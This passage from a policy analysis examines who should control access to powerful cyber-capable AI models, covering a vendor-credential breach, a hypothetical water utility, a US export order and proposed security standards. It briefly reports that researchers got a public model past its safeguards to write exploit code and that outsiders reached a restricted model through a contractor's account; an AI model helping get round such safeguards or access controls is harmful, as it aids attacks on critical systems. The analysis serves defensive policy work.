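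| Fable and Mythos | Approved Mythos users | Fable: only what anyone can buy. Mythos: most of what the model can do | Classifiers send some honest work to a weaker model |
| Internal only | The developer's staff and some vendors | Whatever that person could open, perhaps without safeguards | No direct access |

All four depend on the developer properly checking its vendors' credentials, so none would by itself have closed the route the contractor used.

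### A water utility and its contractor

Suppose a regional water utility serves 300,000 people and has two IT staff. It runs Windows in its offices and buys its pump controllers from a manufacturer. A security contractor with ten analysts looks after it and 39 similar utilities. By September, hackers had carried out a wave of attacks on American water systems, apparently using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026).

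The April version of Glasswing would have admitted neither the utility nor the contractor. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of its June partners would affect 100 million people, while an attack on this utility would affect 300,000. The utility would still have benefited from Microsoft's repairs to Windows, and might have benefited again if the manufacturer of its controllers joined in June. But nobody would have checked whether the utility had left a pump controller open to the internet.

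Under Trusted Access, the utility could apply for Blue access and might not have to pay the full price. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, with water systems among the first due to receive it. After the attacks, it had offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and assistance. OpenAI says the recipients' teams used this to check code and settings, write patches and confirm the fixes while the water kept running. OpenAI is also starting a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among American state and local bodies, to train water operators and help them sort their findings. This is close to the distribution Ee and Kraprayoon called for, though a company is paying for it rather than a government.

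The utility's two IT staff would probably want to give their login to the contractor, who understands security better. OpenAI's terms forbid that without written consent. They do permit a managed service, which OpenAI describes as one where the contractor's trained staff operate the model and the utility receives only the outcome. This also leaves fewer accounts to protect, since the contractor needs only ten, whereas two people at each of the 40 utilities would need 80.

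However, those ten are more useful to a thief. The contractor may well need Red access to prove that a flaw is dangerous, and its files would describe the weaknesses of 40 water systems. An intruder who copied those files would not need the model. The contractor should therefore give each analyst a named account and a hardware key, limit each one to a few clients, and store every client's findings separately. A utility can ask for all of this in its contract, which is easier than building its own security team.

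The utility could sign up for Fable the same day and use it for ordinary programming. Some of its security questions would go to the weaker model, which may be good enough to notice an open connection or an old password. The contractor would apply for Mythos. If somebody stole the utility's Fable account, the model would pose no more danger to the water supply than before, though the thief might be able to read what the staff had typed into it.

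If developers kept such models internal, the utility would depend on one of those developers choosing to examine its controllers, while an attacker could download GLM-5.3. Internal-only deployment is the worst option for this utility unless the developer shares its findings widely and the model is so far ahead that attackers have nothing comparable.

The utility would probably do best with a public model or Blue access for its own staff and the stronger model for a few of the contractor's analysts. Few people would then hold a dangerous credential, and the utility would not need skills it can't afford. It would still have to install the fixes on pumps it can't easily switch off, and fund the work once the subsidy runs out. OpenAI wants customers to use up the $1 billion within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points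 out that the offer also installs OpenAI's models in the systems that run water treatment, so a utility should find out what the service will cost after the six months before accepting it.

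## Who should control the gate

In April, Anthropic alone decided to withhold Mythos Preview, chose who could use it and set the terms for its vendors. The week after Bloomberg reported the breach, the law and policy journal Just Security published an essay arguing that no company should have that much discretion.

### The case for a power to pause

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview reasonable. But only the company's own judgement kept the model off general sale, because no regulator could have required the restriction or stopped a wide release. The next company might decide differently, or publish its model's weights, which nobody could then recall. The essay treats the breach as further cause for alarm and concludes that governments need the power to test a model before wide release and to stop the release if the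 risk is too great.

The essay would use the same threshold as California's AI safety law, SB 53, which is 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 only requires companies to report how they are addressing such risks, whereas the essay would let a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, stop them. It also suggests licensing the largest training runs, since only a handful of firms make the chips they require.

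Most of this argument would hold even if the breach had never happened, because one company being careful doesn't ensure that its competitors will be. The breach adds evidence that private security can fail even at a company with strong reasons to get it right, which supports having some outside check.

The breach doesn't show that a regulator with the power to pause releases would have prevented the failure. In the essay's design, the regulator gets involved only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available, which Anthropic did not want to do. A pause order on 7 April would have required Anthropic to do what it was already doing, and the contractor's credential would still have worked. A pause could make such a breach more likely, since outside evaluators would probably keep their access while the regulator waited for test results.

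Government inspectors might have caught the fault by testing whether a vendor's account could open models it was not supposed to. But that would require the power to inspect security, and the essay argues for power over releases.

An American pause power would not have stopped the Chinese company Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 either. Licensing large training runs might miss such a model even if it were developed in the United States, because Z.ai says all of GLM-5.3's improvement came from further training of an existing model. The essay accepts that chip controls are only a delaying measure.

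### Waiting, and the fear of political leverage

In *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, Tom Uren (2026) advised the government to gather evidence before regulating. He wanted officials to find out how many zero-days each new model uncovers, how severe they are, whether software makers patch them, and what older and open-weight models can find. He doubted that holding a model back for 90 days would achieve much, because the former Google engineer Niels Provos had used older models to rediscover flaws found by Mythos. Uren also noted that the White House had so far resisted only the more cautious company, opposing Anthropic's plan to add partners but not OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-5.5 to every customer.

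Researchers have since answered several of his questions, but only in the autumn, after GLM-5.3 had ended most of the head start. By the time a government has good evidence about one model, it will usually be making rules for the next. His advice to watch and learn also depends on officials getting information about incidents. Anthropic has published no findings about the April breach, so officials who followed his advice would have learned little from it unless the company told them privately. The advice therefore works better with a duty to report incidents than with no new rules at all.

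The Stimson Center worried that a government could use safety measures to discipline companies it dislikes. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that without a shared standard for access, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and one already in trouble can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Others may not want to refuse, because being a trusted partner helps them win government contracts.

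### The order of 12 June

Both think tanks wrote after the government used export controls against Anthropic in June, and that order is much of the evidence for their worry. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. CEPA, an American think tank, says the US and Britain had both reviewed the model before its release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

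Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered it to end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

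The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It also said that every other model it tested, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed two models over something people could do with many others, though Anthropic was not a neutral tester.

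Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Center for Data Innovation objected that the two sides had settled the matter through private letters, leaving no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

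Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order had a plausible but awkward legal basis. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Officials can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation. The law fits model weights well because people can transfer them. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

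The order lends some support to the fear of political leverage. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated. But two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking skill in general. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, and rejected the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Outsiders can't determine the motive, and the same private letter would serve either purpose, which is a good reason to want published rules.

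### Whether nationality would have stopped the intruders

A ban on foreign nationals would have stopped the April breach only by luck, because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will share access with friends. None of the main accounts gives the nationality of the contractor or of the other members of the Discord group. If the contractor was foreign, the ban would have forced Anthropic to close the account, and the group would have lost its way in. An American contractor would have kept access.

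A ban would also have relied on the kind of check that apparently failed. A server that does not check whether an account covers Mythos Preview is unlikely to check whether the account holder may use the model under export law. Even a correct record of the contractor's citizenship would not have revealed who else was using the account. Switching the model off for everybody would have cut off the group, but also all the defenders.

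The June order did reach vendors, since "any foreign national" includes their foreign staff. But it sorted vendor staff by citizenship, not by whether their work required the model.

It may still have the useful side effect of making developers identify each user, since they have to know who a user is to check their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Many companies still let a whole team share one key, so the key doesn't identify the person using it.

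### A voluntary review that works like a licence

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed a less restrictive measure, Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with the government to select those partners. The order says that it creates no licence requirement. Just Security pointed out in another article that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

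Fortune (2026) reported that officials reviewed the draft framework with the companies in early August, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, so it would not apply to a model like GLM-5.3 even if an American company made it.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result "de facto" licensing in the title of an article for Lawfare, a website on national security law. He sets out his reasoning in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. First the government forced one company to withdraw its models. Then OpenAI replaced its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given it the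 "green light" for a broad release. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has seen a rival lose its best product will ask permission first. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also notes that because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers.

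Conner's description fits what happened better than "voluntary" does, though there are only two cases and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

The published order influences releases but does little about credentials. Its "insider-risk" protections apply to the government's own access. These are sensible, because every official who tests a model could leak it, but the order sets no such conditions for a developer's vendors. The unpublished framework might, but outsiders can't check.

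The officials' preview could also use up part of the defenders' head start. Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models lasted about 20 weeks, so a 30-day wait would have shortened the other partners' head start by roughly a fifth. The loss would be smaller if officials tested the model while the developer was still finishing its own checks.

### Auditors and bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a nonbinding safety accord with the president on 29 September. They met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December, but that the accord has no penalties for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to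 ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

Whether any of this reaches vendors depends on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests would have missed the April fault, while one who tried to reach other models through a sample of vendors' accounts would have had a good chance of finding it. The January standards are the best opportunity in Washington to address the kind of failure that happened in April, provided that "internal" controls include the accounts a company gives to outsiders.

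Congress has passed no law on these problems. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner calls two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of them. He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The power to restrict models would not cover a vendor's accounts, but the requirements could if Congress included security among them. A law might also make developers liable for harm their models cause other people. That would probably not have covered the April breach, when the model presumably did what its users asked and the mistake was letting them in. Government evaluators inside the companies might notice a careless vendor arrangement, but only if a law placed them there and required them to check for one.

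A statute could reduce the risk of political misuse in ways that private letters can't. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Critics reply that industry would capture a new regulator, or that politicians would use it for their own purposes. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, answers that the June dispute already had both problems, since company claims were unverified and there was no structured process. That is partly fair, but a badly designed agency would last longer than a mishandled dispute.

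### European and state law

European law comes closer to covering the April failure. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The cybersecurity duty plausibly covers credentials, though it doesn't mention them, because a server that lets a vendor's contractor open the wrong model looks like a failure to protect that model.

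But "adequate" is vague. Just Security complained in April that neither the Act nor its guidance states how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Incident reporting has a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning particular products, but not for the models inside them. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act partly fills this gap by asking for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether two weeks of building websites would count as serious.

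Just Security assumes that the Act covers Mythos. That was less obvious in April, when all the named launch partners were American, than after French and German organisations joined in June. RUSI notes that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, with help from independent experts. If the Act applies, the Commission could ask Anthropic what the April investigation found, although there is no public sign that it has.

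The two American state laws would have achieved less, and neither lets a regulator halt a release. California's SB 53 makes unauthorised access to weights a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and the Discord group reportedly did not obtain the weights or harm anyone. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

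### Minimum standards for everyone with access

Setting minimum security standards for everyone who handles access, and requiring all of them to report breaches, is a narrower proposal than any power over releases and fits the April breach better. RUSI supplies the principles for the standards, which come from decades of ordinary security practice. People should get only the access their work requires, for only as long as they need it. After the summer's incidents with models under test, LawAI's managing director for US law, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". LawAI wants mandatory reporting, along with powers to investigate serious incidents.

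Applied to a hosted model like Mythos Preview, the two ideas might produce rules like these:

| Who has access | Minimum duty | Whom to tell about a breach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regularly test that each account opens only approved models | Regulator, partners and affected vendors | Staff time, and admitting failures |
| Cloud provider | Run the same test on its own platform | Developer | A second set of checks |
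| Vendor and its subcontractors | List every person with access and remove them when the job ends | Every developer whose data or models are involved | Less freedom to move staff between projects |
| Large partner | Approve each user by name | Developer | An administrator's time |
| Small partner | The same, or use the model through a shared service | Developer or the service | Money, or dependence on the service |

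The first row covers the most likely cause of the breach, an account that could open models it shouldn't have been able to. The test has to be a real attempt to open such a model, because a questionnaire would only record what the developer believes its settings are.

A reporting requirement would have done less to shorten the intrusion. If Anthropic learned of the group from Bloomberg, even a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report on about 24 April, when the group had already had access for more than two weeks. But the report would have given the Glasswing partners a definite warning, and a regulator grounds to ask for the usage records that could show whether anyone had tried to build exploits.

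A report might have been more useful after the theft from Mercor. If Mercor had been required to tell Anthropic exactly what the stolen data revealed, Anthropic could have prepared before the launch for outsiders who knew its naming pattern. Mercor may have told Anthropic voluntarily, but nobody has published what it told its clients.

Small partners would find the standard harder to afford than large ones. If meeting it cost each partner $20,000 a year for hardware keys, record-keeping and an outside check, Microsoft could easily pay, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone would probably turn down the model. Rules meant to make wider access safer could then increase large firms' dominance of the list. At that price, the $4 million that Anthropic donated to open-source security organisations would cover 200 small partners for one year, with nothing left for repairing flaws.

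Other arrangements would be cheaper. A foundation or security contractor could hold the accounts for many small organisations, as in the water utility's case, and meet the standard once for all of them. Regulators could also set lighter rules for users whose accounts block exploit writing than for those whose accounts allow it. The developer could also cover the cost, since it chose to restrict the model and decides who needs it.

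Small partners might also hide a breach if they expected to lose access for reporting it. Uren discusses this problem in the same newsletter, when writing about a new Australian board that reviews major cyber incidents. The law forbids the board from assigning blame, which should encourage companies to cooperate, but he thinks it will stop the board from saying plainly that a company neglected its security. He prefers Australia's rule for transport accidents, under which investigators can say who was at fault but nobody can use their report as evidence in court. An inquiry under a similar rule could establish whether Anthropic or its vendor was at fault for the April breach, which the public still does not know.

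Because formal standards take years to write, RUSI suggests starting with a few basic disclosure rules and adding the rest later. Anthropic could take the first step without waiting for a government. It already makes new Glasswing members meet unpublished security requirements, and it could publish them and apply them to its vendors too.
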